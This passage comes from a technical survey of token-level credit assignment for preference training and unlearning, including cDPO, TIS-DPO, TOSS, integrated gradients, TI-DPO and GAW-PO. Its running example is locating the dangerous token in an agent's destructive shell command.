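| DPO after fine-tuning | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| DPO from the base model | 70.5% | 29.4% |
| RPO | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

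cDPO had the highest accuracy for every model on both tests, but some of its leads over RPO were tiny. On GSM8K it led by 4.0 points for DeepSeekMath and by 0.4 for the smaller Llama. On MATH500, the lead of 0.2 points for DeepSeekMath amounts to a single problem.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from finding the right tokens. cDPO ran at twice the learning rate of the other methods to make up for its smaller weights. It also keeps full weight on every token of the correct answer while reducing the weight of common tokens in the wrong one, so training tends to raise the probability of tokens that both answers share. In a comparison on the smaller Llama, the probability of correct answers rose under cDPO and fell under DPO. RPO also works against this fall, which may explain why its results are so close to cDPO's. A control with random weights would help separate the two effects,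 but the main comparison doesn't include one.

### The claim of 0.002%

Lin and colleagues state that their method needs as little as 0.002% of the compute of rollouts on GSM8K. For 7,500 wrong answers, they count 78,393 passes to train the two models and 15,000 to score the answers. They divide this by the rollouts' 581,425 extra tokens per answer:

$$\frac{78{,}393 + 2 \times 7{,}500}{581{,}425 \times 7{,}500} \approx 0.002\%$$

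The numerator and denominator of this fraction are in different units, because each pass in the numerator processes a whole answer of about 135 tokens, while each step in the denominator generates one token. Counting tokens in both raises the figure to about 0.3%.

The calculation also leaves out the 64 answers per problem that supplied the training data. At 135 tokens each, they add about 65 million tokens, which brings the total to about 1.8% of the rollouts, or more than 800 times the claimed share. The saving is still large, and some of the sampling would be needed anyway to build pairs for DPO. Processing existing text is also faster than generating it one token at a time, so the saving in running time may be greater than the saving in tokens.

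The advantage is smaller for tool calls, since rollouts from every position of a 30-token call take only about 28,000 tokens. Training on as many examples as Lin and colleagues used would process about as many tokens as rollouts for 80 calls, even if each example were only a 30-token call. Rollouts are therefore the better choice for a developer with a handful of incidents. Two trained models make more sense for thousands of calls, or when running each continuation in a sandbox is slow.

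### Weights for chat safety

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, applied a contrastive estimate to chat safety. Their weight uses the pure ratio:

$$w_t = k \exp\Big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\Big(\log \frac{P^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, L,\, U\Big)\Big)$$

The clamp replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. Liu and colleagues set $k=1$, $L=-0.5$ and $U=1.5$, with $\mu=1$ for the chosen response and $\mu=-1$ for the rejected one. The clamp prevents an infinite ratio at the end of a call, but it also makes the penalty quite unselective. In a rejected response, the most suspicious token gets a weight of 1.65 and a neutral one gets 1. For the December command, about 33% of the penalty would still go to routine tokens. Weights in chosen responses can reach 4.5, so the method may work mainly by reinforcing safe tokens.

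The researchers built the two models in three ways. First, they prompted a single model to be either a harmless or a harmful assistant. Second, they fine-tuned one copy on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. Third, they trained one copy with DPO and another with DPO after swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe. PKU and HH are preference datasets.

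| Training | LLaMA2-7B, PKU | LLaMA2-7B, HH | Mistral-7B, PKU | Mistral-7B, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| TIS-DPO, opposite prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained pair | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

These gains are large, but the models are now old and the tests involve no tools, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The control with random weights cut the share of safe responses to 21%, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Liu and colleagues drew those weights from between $L$ and $U$, so about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. Equal weights, a fairer control, gave 74.9% safe responses on the PKU data with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 96.7% for the best version.

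Opposite prompts barely helped on these datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the responses being different from what the model would have written. When the model generated its own training pairs, the version with opposite prompts gave 68.3% safe responses, compared with 49.8% for DPO and 81.3% for the DPO-trained pair. Prompting seems to give more useful scores on the model's own text.

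### Removing unsafe tokens from training data

A more recent method uses the ratio to clean data before training. Companies often fine-tune a safe model on their own examples, which can make it less safe. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TOSS, a method that scores each token in the new data by its log-probability under a safety-degraded model minus its log-probability under a model trained on useful data. TOSS ranks all the tokens together and leaves the highest-scoring 10% out of the training loss.

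The researchers tested it on a mixture of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's answers to those of the same model fine-tuned on the full mixture. A score of 50% means no difference. SEAL is an earlier method that removes whole examples.

| Method | Safety, HH | Safety, HEx-PHI | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
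| Random tokens removed | 52.5% | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9% | 93.8% | 68.9% |

TOSS-Pro finds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the safety-degraded model's training data, and trains that model further before the final scoring. Both models were necessary, because usefulness fell significantly with only the safety-degraded model and safety did not improve with only the useful one.

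A method can win most safety comparisons and still leave a model that complies with many harmful requests. In one test, Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the bad model's training data but included them in the data to be cleaned. TOSS won 90.8% of the comparisons on HEx-PHI, but the model trained on the cleaned data still complied with 53.0% of the harmful requests, down from 87.6%. The bad model thus helped reduce harm even though its training data left out one kind of harm in the data to be cleaned.

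A targeted penalty on tool calls needs more accurate scores than TOSS does, because penalising a harmless token can damage useful behaviour, while leaving it out of training does little harm. The largest shifts towards the unsafe model occurred in the first few tokens of a response, where an agreement to help replaces a refusal. A dangerous tool call has no such opening, and the token that makes it dangerous may come last, as `~/` does.

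For unlearning, even very simple models can supply the two probabilities. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna et al., 2025) compared models trained with and without the material to forget, marked tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a threshold, and unlearned the five-token window around each one. Models that predict each token from only the previous two or four tokens did about as well as 7-billion-parameter language models and took up roughly 20 megabytes. Such a small model would be a poor choice for agents because it can't take the user's request into account. It might learn that `~/` is suspicious after a folder name, but it couldn't tell whether the user had asked to delete the home directory.

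### One model in two contexts

A developer can avoid training extra models by scoring the same text twice with one model, changing only the context. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, call their version TokenUnlearn. For each question and answer to forget, they mask all the nouns in the question and measure how much the probability of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_t = \big|\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t})\big|$$

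where $\tilde{x}$ is the masked question. They rescale this number, combine it with the model's uncertainty at that position in a 70:30 mixture, and unlearn only the top 20% of tokens.

On TOFU, a test with made-up authors, selecting tokens this way improved both forgetting and retention over uniform unlearning for all four unlearning methods and all three models. With the simplest method on Llama-2-7B, a measure of how much unwanted text could still be extracted fell from 0.163 to 0.072, while the same measure for text to keep rose from 0.418 to 0.630. Gains were smaller on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge. With the NPO method on Qwen-3-8B, accuracy fell from 42.6% to 40.8% on hazardous biology questions and rose from 57.1% to 61.6% on general questions. Because the baseline was uniform unlearning, these results don't show how much better the selected tokens are than an equal number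 of random ones.

Wu and Zhou acknowledge that masking nouns is a rule of thumb and works less well when the text refers to facts through pronouns. They also did not test whether an attacker could recover the forgotten knowledge. An independent paper, *Learning What to Forget* (2026), found that scores from auxiliary models and from masking ranked labelled tokens only slightly better than chance.

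For tool calls, this method could mark the wrong tokens. The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the change, so a high score means the token depends on the request, not that it is dangerous. If the user had asked the agent to delete `tests/`, masking that name in the request would make `tests/` much less probable in the call. The request gave no reason to delete `~/`, so the probability of `~/` might hardly change. Tokens that the request does not explain may be more suspicious, but they also include flags and punctuation.

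### Framing and style

Changing the context can also shift probabilities for reasons unrelated to the outcome. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested this on 400 solutions that Qwen3 models wrote for 100 mathematics problems. They left each solution unchanged and recomputed its token probabilities after one of two prompts. One prompt called the solution correct and praised it lavishly; the other called it wrong and condemned it. If the changes in probability reflected correctness, the two prompts should have pushed tokens in opposite directions.

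The likelihoods of over 82% of tokens hardly changed under either prompt. Of the tokens whose likelihoods changed noticeably under both, 91.4–95.8% shifted in the same direction. Words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But" often shifted a lot, while digits and operators usually stayed nearly the same. The shifts therefore reflected framing and style more than the steps that determine the answer.

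The extreme wording was not the cause. The researchers repeated the test with three other pairs of prompts, this time measuring changes across the whole vocabulary. When the prompts simply stated that the solution was right or wrong, 88.9–92.2% of the noticeable changes went in the same direction under both prompts, and 4.9–5.8% reversed. Even when the prompts contained complete correct and incorrect solutions, 63.7–65.3% went in the same direction and 19.1–21.2% reversed.

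In a training test, He and colleagues used the direction of large shifts to decide whether to reward or penalise a token. This reversed the usual GRPO signal for only about 1.5–5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates and the model began repeating words such as "the" and "but". Slightly reducing the weight of sensitive tokens instead raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 36.7% with GRPO to 43.6%. Slightly increasing their weight also improved on GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show that these tokens are unimportant.

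Some of this problem comes from comparing a prompt with no prompt. Any added text may make "Therefore" more or less likely. Comparing the two opposite prompts directly cancels whatever they have in common:

$$d_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c^-, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c^+, y_{<t})$$

where $c^-$ describes careless behaviour and $c^+$ careful behaviour. *RLCSD* (2026) uses a similar contrast between correct and incorrect hints in a shared template, to reduce what it calls "privilege-induced style drift". For an agent, the two prompts could be identical except for the words "careful" and "careless".

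A two-sided score can fail to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested one with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, averaging the score over each solution. Correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones 50.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding token scores to training in five different ways gave accuracies of 24.2–33.9%, compared with 64.2% for GRPO alone. Results were better in a biology task with Qwen3-8B, where the added context was the correct answer. Correct solutions scored higher than incorrect ones 81.3–92.4% of the time, and training on the scores improved results by 26.8–28.0%.

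Developers can run the same check on tool calls before training. If the average score doesn't separate dangerous calls from safe ones, it is unlikely to identify the right tokens. A score may also pass only because dangerous calls differ in style from safe ones. The prompt should not describe the call being scored, because models tend to repeat what is in their context. A warning that mentions `~/` may therefore make `~/` more likely. Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove this effect by scoring each solution with feedback written about a different one, but the scores remained unreliable.

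Tool calls contain few words like "Therefore", so style may be less of a problem than in mathematics. But agents still differ in how they write the same call. One may write `-rf` where another writes `-r -f`, and some put every path in quotation marks.

### Few dangerous examples, or someone else's

The bad model is trained on bad outputs, which are easy to collect in mathematics. Before training, the smaller Llama in the cDPO experiments answered 44% of GSM8K problems and 83% of MATH500 problems incorrectly. Dangerous calls may be harder to collect. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 1,300 dangerous calls takes about 1.3 million attempts.

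To test the effect of using fewer examples, Li and colleagues trained the bad model for TOSS on 1,300, 1,000 or 500 harmful examples, this time with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the win rate on HEx-PHI against ordinary fine-tuning.

| Harmful examples | TOSS | TOSS-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 69.9% | 74.4% |
| 1,000 | 56.0% | 74.1% |
| 500 | 43.8% | 73.9% |

With 500 examples, TOSS was worse than doing nothing. TOSS-Pro fixed this almost completely with two rounds of refinement, but it took its extra examples from the data it was cleaning, which included thousands of harmful ones. A developer with 50 dangerous calls doesn't have that many to draw from. These results also come from chat, where harm takes many forms, and a narrow class of mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder may need fewer examples.

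If the training set is small, the bad model may also memorise the calls in it. When the developer scores those same calls, the model gives every memorised token a probability near 1, so the ratio is close to $1/P^+$. Like cDPO's score, it then marks any rare token, including an unusual folder name. The developer can avoid this by dividing the dangerous calls into groups and scoring each group with a model trained on the others.

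Dangerous examples from another model are easier to obtain, but training on them can teach the wrong contrast. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on pairs from different sources. Models were safest when they had written both the chosen and the rejected responses themselves. Taking the chosen responses from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, gave some of the worst safety results, although scores on general tests hardly changed. With GPT-4o's responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell chosen responses from rejected ones. *More is Less* concludes that the models had learned superficial differences in style instead of safety.

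They did not test localisers, but a contrastive estimate probably has the same weakness. If the safe calls come from an agent that writes `-r -f` and the dangerous ones from an agent that writes `-rf`, the ratio will mark `-rf`. The two groups would also be easy to tell apart, so the scores could pass Nguyen and colleagues' check for the wrong reason. The check is therefore more informative when one agent wrote all the calls.

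When an agent has produced too few dangerous calls of its own, a developer can repair each one with as few changes as possible and train the safe model on the repaired versions. Both models then learn from calls written in nearly the same style. A diff between each original and its repair already identifies the changed tokens with almost no compute, so the two models are worth training only if they can also score new dangerous calls that nobody has repaired.

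## Using gradients to score tokens

Computing a gradient requires only one trained model, while a contrastive estimate requires two. A gradient shows how much a number would change if each of its inputs changed slightly. A single backward pass, which works through a neural network from output to input, can compute the gradient for all of the network's inputs. One pass can therefore score every token in a dangerous call without a harmless version of the call or any rollouts.

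Researchers use three different gradients for this, and they are easy to confuse. (An embedding is the vector of numbers that represents a token at a model's input.)

| Gradient | Of what | With respect to | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger gradient | The monitor's danger score | The embeddings of the call's tokens | Which tokens is the danger score sensitive to? |
| Output gradient | One of the policy's predictions | The embeddings of earlier tokens | Which tokens does this prediction depend on? |
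| Parameter gradient | The log-probability of one token | The policy's parameters | What else would change if training penalised this token? |

Only the danger gradient measures danger. A token can strongly affect the policy's next prediction and still be harmless, and the parameter gradient concerns the side effects of a penalty.

### The danger gradient

Write $e_t$ for the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $e_v$ for the embedding of a replacement $v$. If the danger score changed in a straight line between the two, the drop from the swap would be

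$$d(y) - d(y_{t \to v}) \approx (e_t - e_v) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} d(y)$$

One forward and one backward pass through the monitor give the gradient at every position, so this formula estimates the effect of every possible single-token swap at once. If the replacement is the zero vector, which stands for the absence of a token, the estimate becomes $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} d(y)$, usually called gradient times input.

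The danger score rarely changes in a straight line. Many monitors compute a raw score $z$ and use the logistic function to convert it to a danger score between 0 and 1. Suppose that replacing `~/` with `build/` in the December command lowers the danger score to 0.05, and that $z$ changes at a steady rate as the embedding moves from one token to the other. The table compares the true drop with the gradient's estimate for three monitors that differ in how certain they are about the original command. The last column shows the estimate from integrated gradients, a remedy described next.

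| Score of the original call | True drop | Gradient | Integrated gradients, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The gradient overestimates the drop for the unsure monitor and almost disappears for the most certain one. The logistic function saturates, becoming nearly flat close to 1, so a small change to the embedding hardly affects the score, even though a full swap would remove the danger. This is a problem for a localiser because the monitor is often surest about the calls that most need attention.

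Differentiating $z$ instead of the danger score solves this for the last step, and in this example it would give an exact answer. But networks also saturate internally, and the points between the embeddings of `~/` and `build/` don't correspond to any text, so nobody trained the monitor on them. A real swap can also change a command abruptly, as when `#` turns the rest of the line into a comment. The replacement with the largest estimated drop may be a nonsensical token, so a developer should consider only plausible replacements and confirm the best few by substituting them.

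### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoid saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $x'$, which represents missing information, and move in a straight line to the real input $x$. For feature $i$ of a function $F$, the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

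In text, each token's embedding has many features, and the token's score is the sum of their attributions. The method's main guarantee is completeness, which means all the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one token and have different scores, that token therefore can't receive zero. An ordinary gradient can be zero in this case. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the function from 0 to 1.

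In practice, a program approximates the integral in steps, each requiring its own gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of steps at 20 to 300. Many steps may fall where the function is flat. In the last row of the table above, the final two of the five steps contribute about 2% of the total. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how gradients from these regions affect the result.

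The choice of baseline matters as much here as the choice of harmless version does for a diff. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector. With that baseline for the whole December command, integrated gradients would not single out `~/`. If the danger score behaved like a product of three factors, one for each of `rm`, `-rf` and `~/`, each token would receive a third of the score. How to divide credit for a joint effect is partly a matter of convention. For the minimum of two numbers that rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller number, while an older method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

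A developer can use the benign variant as the baseline instead. If the two versions line up position by position, the tokens they share have a difference of zero and get no attribution. If only one token differs, completeness makes its attribution equal to the entire drop in the danger score, which the developer could also measure with two ordinary calls to the monitor. So integrated gradients are worth the extra compute only when the versions differ in several places and the developer wants to know how much each difference matters.

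### Gradients compared with real substitutions

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the true effects of replacing a language model's internal activations. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. These figures don't transfer directly to replacing tokens, but the approximation is the same.

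Missing an effect is worse for a localiser than exaggerating one, because a later substitution test can correct an exaggerated score but skips tokens that the gradient ranked low. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of missed effects. The first is saturated attention, where an attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient through it is tiny. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when its underlying score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001 this is about 6.9, far beyond the small changes a gradient describes. The second is cancellation, which occurs when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs.

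*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from curvature, and corrects for it with one extra term:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $M$ is the output of interest, $a$ is the original activation, $\delta$ is the change, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The correction requires only the product of $H$ and $\delta$, not the whole matrix. In the example with the danger score of 0.95, it would raise the estimated drop from 0.28 to 1.02, much closer to the true 0.90. At 0.999, it would raise the estimate only from 0.01 to 0.06, when the true drop is 0.95, because the curvature near the original call doesn't reflect a steep fall that begins much further away.

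### Weights from the policy's own predictions

TI-DPO, a variant of DPO, uses the output gradient. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, run the policy over a response, take the highest logit at the last position, and differentiate it with respect to each earlier token's embedding. A token's importance $I_t$ is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient, divided by the total for the response. Because these scores are noisy, the researchers blend them with a bell curve that peaks in the middle of the response:

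$$w_t = 0.7\, I_t + 0.3\, P_t, \qquad P_t \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{t-\mu}{T/4}\Big)^2\Big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and $\mu$ is its midpoint. The curve is also meant to offset the tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a text. TI-DPO uses the weights on both the chosen and the rejected response, and adds a loss that pulls newly generated responses towards the chosen one and away from the rejected one.

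These weights don't suit tool calls. At the end of the December command, the model's most confident prediction is that the call ends, so $I_t$ measures how much each token contributes to that prediction, not to the deletion of the home directory. The bell curve makes this worse because `~/` comes last. For six tokens, it gives `tests/` and `patches/` nearly four times as much weight as `~/`.

Yang and colleagues report that TI-DPO averaged 62.3 across six benchmarks and three models, compared with 57.7 for DPO and 62.1 for GRPO. It is doubtful how much of this comes from the gradient, because the bell curve, which ignores the tokens' content, did almost as well on its own. In a test of different mixtures, the bell curve alone scored 79.8 on GSM8K and 80.8 on a test of following instructions, the gradient alone scored 80.2 and 81.0, and the 70:30 blend scored 81.0 and 81.9.

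The evidence on safety is limited. TI-DPO scored 62.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, compared with 56.7 for DPO and 62.5 for TIS-DPO. Yang and colleagues also show the token weights for a bad answer to a question about a headache, where "painkillers", "casually" and "fine" were weighted highest. Those weights are sensible, but they come from a single example, and the formula has no term for harm.

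Two other teams could not reproduce the gains. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, trained a Llama-3-8B model with several methods and compared its answers with GPT-4's. After correction for length, the model won 9.2% of comparisons before this training, 9.9% after TI-DPO and 22.9% after DPO. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because they used settings tuned in an earlier search for DPO but not for TI-DPO. The other team left out the additional loss and found that TI-DPO averaged 40.9% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for DPO.

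### What the parameter gradient measures

The size of a token's parameter gradient mostly reflects how improbable the token was. In *ConfPO*, a study of preference training, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found a strong negative correlation between the size of a token's gradient and its probability. They also judged that a separate backward pass for each token would take too much compute, so they selected tokens by probability instead, training only on those below the response's average.

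In the December command, the average probability is 0.70 and only `~/` falls below it, so this rule would find the right token. Like cDPO, though, it would also select rare but harmless tokens and miss habitual mistakes.

The gradient's direction is more informative. Penalising a rejected token moves the parameters a small step against its gradient $g_t$. If $g^+$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $\eta$ is the step size, this changes the chosen response's log-probability by about $-\eta\, g_t \cdot g^+$. The penalty therefore also suppresses the chosen response when the dot product is positive, and makes it more likely when the dot product is negative.

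### GAW-PO step by step

Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, turn this dot product into token weights for DPO. Deng, Ren and colleagues estimated a similar interaction in mathematics from the model's internal states, but GAW-PO computes it from the gradients themselves:

1. Compute a gradient for each chosen response. Divide each token's contribution by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, so that surprising tokens don't dominate the result.
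2. Average these gradients over the whole dataset to get a direction that represents good responses in general.
3. For each rejected token, compute the dot product of its gradient with that of its own chosen response, and another with the average. Keep the larger of the two as the token's score $s_t$.
4. Convert the scores into weights:

$$w_t = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

5. Train the full model with DPO, using these weights on the rejected response and a weight of 1 on every token of the chosen one.

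Taking the larger dot product protects a token if suppressing it would hurt either its own chosen response or good responses in general. The researchers calculate the weights only once, before training.

Computing a separate gradient over all 7 billion parameters for every token would take too much compute, so the team attaches a low-rank probe, a set of small matrices that represent the 64 strongest components of each of the model's weight matrices. The probe has about 160 million parameters, which the team uses only to measure gradients and never trains. They also use a form of differentiation that computes the dot product of every rejected token's gradient with one direction in a single pass, without storing the individual gradients. Scoring 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, or about 1.1 GPU-seconds per pair, compared with about 40 GPU-hours for one training run.

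Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99%, 0.97 percentage points more than DPO. It did better on a set of reasoning problems (49.8% against 45.5%) but worse on GPQA (29.8% against 33.3%). However, GAW-PO used five times DPO's learning rate. At the same rate, the two methods performed similarly for large values of DPO's $\beta$, so the learning rate may explain much of the gain.

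The methods differed more clearly when $\beta$ was very small, which lets the model move far from its reference copy. At $\beta = 0.002$, the model trained with ordinary DPO lost almost all its ability, while GAW-PO had its best results. The table compares GAW-PO with two controls at that setting. The uniform weight of 0.489 is the average of GAW-PO's weights.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
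|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7% | 62.4% |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.5% | 53.9% |

Halving the penalty alone prevented most of the collapse. Choosing the weights by gradient added another 2.1 points, over half of which came from HumanEval+. This is still good evidence that the weights carry information, especially for code, where a rejected program often shares much of its structure with a good one. The experiments did not cover safety or agents.

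### A softer penalty, not a mask

GAW-PO can't isolate a single token because its weights span a narrow range. It divides each score by the largest absolute score, which puts every score between −1 and 1, and then applies the logistic function, which puts every weight between $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$ and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The most heavily penalised token in a response therefore gets at most about 2.7 times the weight of the least penalised. If `~/` in the December command received the highest possible weight and the other five tokens the lowest, about 23% of DPO's push would still go to routine tokens, compared with 45% without weights and about 12% for cDPO.

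A developer could sharpen the weights by multiplying the scores by a constant before the last step. With a factor of 5, the weights could range from 0.007 to 0.993. Dutulescu and colleagues suggest this kind of change for future work. Multiplying the scores would also amplify any errors in them.

The ranking itself looks useful. In one rejected answer about chemical compounds, "acid" received a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Tokens that began an error usually received more weight than those that completed it, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues recommended.

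GAW-PO handles near-identical pairs badly, though. It gives the shared tokens full weight in the chosen call and perhaps 0.3 in the rejected one, so they no longer cancel as they do in ordinary DPO, and training would raise the probability of `rm -rf`. If the chosen output is a question to the user, only the average direction can keep training from penalising `rm`, and only if the dataset contains enough safe deletions. The next section covers another option, learning the weights from conflicts with behaviour the developer wants to keep.

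### Do the scores reflect the model's behaviour?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what determines a model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that removing the top-ranked tokens and checking whether the output changes is not a reliable test of faithfulness, because such tests could not distinguish a bad attribution from a misbehaving model or an unnatural input.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) address the last of these problems in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to classify film reviews and news articles. For each text, an attribution method ranked the tokens, and they masked the top 10%. A second language model, the editor, then filled the gaps with words intended to change the classification. If the classification stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A more faithful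 method should need fewer masked tokens to change the classification.

The editors produced much more natural texts than replacing tokens with a symbol for unknown words. For the general instruction-following version of Gemma, the symbol made 97–100% of film reviews abnormally improbable, compared with 1–11% with the editors. The version fine-tuned for classification was much less sensitive to damaged text.

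The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked for two collections of film reviews, averaged over three editors. Texts whose classification never changed count as 50%, which makes the methods look more alike than they are.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | General, SST-2 | General, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
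| Erasing one token at a time | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

The size of the gradient worked best on the fine-tuned model. This makes sense because a large gradient means *some* change at that position would matter, and the editor can find it. Gradient times input estimates only the effect of moving towards the zero vector. Integrated gradients did no better than chance on the fine-tuned model, despite their theoretical guarantees. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, well below the recommended minimum of 20, so more steps might have helped.

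Gradient size and erasure, the two best methods on the fine-tuned model, lost most of their advantage over a random order on the general model. On IMDB, gradient times input kept more of its advantage, and integrated gradients gained a small one. When the general model classified news articles, no method consistently beat a random order. For tool calls, this suggests taking danger gradients from a classifier trained specifically to detect danger, not from a general language model prompted for a verdict. However, none of these tests involved commands, and a film review usually contains many words that show the reviewer's opinion, while a dangerous call may contain only one word that shows the danger.

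*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares methods while each retains the same amount of the text, and finds that some spread their scores over many tokens instead of singling out a few. Such scores would be little use for a targeted penalty, even if they were faithful. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests both gradient methods and ReAgent, which replaces each token with plausible alternatives, on six models but only seven prompts.

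### Compute and access

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so computing one danger gradient takes about as much as three judgements by the same monitor. Trying 8 alternatives at each of 30 positions takes 240 judgements. Integrated gradients lose most of this advantage because 20 to 300 steps take as much compute as about 60 to 900 judgements. For short calls, a single gradient followed by a few real substitutions is probably the better use of compute. In training, TI-DPO needs one extra backward pass per response and takes about twice as long as DPO.

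All of these methods need access to a model's weights. Developers using TI-DPO or GAW-PO already have them, since they are training the policy. The danger gradient needs the monitor's weights, so the monitor can't be a commercial model that developers can only query. It also can't be AgentTrust's rules or a sandbox, since neither has a derivative. In those cases, the developer would have to train a neural network to imitate the monitor, and the gradient would also reflect the imitation's mistakes.

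Even if the developer has access to the monitor, it may split text into tokens differently from the policy. For example, the monitor might treat `~/` as one token where the policy writes `~` and `/` separately. The danger gradient then gives one score for both policy tokens, so the developer has to decide how to divide it between them before training.

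## How often the methods find the right tokens

Every method described so far gives each token a score. Most of the evidence for these scores is indirect, because it shows only whether training with them made a model better or worse on some test. Checking the scores themselves requires examples in which someone has already marked the right tokens. The best such check comes from unlearning, where *Learning What to Forget* compares eight scores with labelled tokens, including the score from its own method, ATWU (Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning).

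### Scores against labels

The experiment uses TOFU, the question-and-answer test with made-up authors. A model first learns all the answers, then the researchers try to make it forget some of them, 10% in the main test, without harming the rest. One question is about the professions of Carmen Montenegro's parents. The answer is that both had respectable professions, the mother as a waitress and the father as an optometrist. The model only needs to forget the names of the professions. The other words are ordinary English, which it needs elsewhere, just as an agent needs `rm -rf`. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also separates unwanted words, which carry private or copyrighted information, from general words.

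The labels come from an earlier study that used a language model to annotate the answers. They are judgements about meaning, not results from replacing a word and checking what changed.

The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen labelled token scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one. The researchers computed it within each answer and averaged it across answers. Random scores give 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

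| Token score | What gets a high score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Tokens the model finds probable | 33 |
| Two language models, two n-gram models, log-probability mask | Tokens whose probability differs between models or inputs | 54–63 |
| Importance, entropy, noun mask | Improbable tokens, uncertain positions, nouns | 67–68 |
| ATWU | Tokens that training can suppress without harming retained data | 75 |

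The first and third rows are partly the same result. In its simplest form, importance is one minus the token's probability, so it ranks tokens in the reverse order of saturation, and if one scores 33, the other must score 67.

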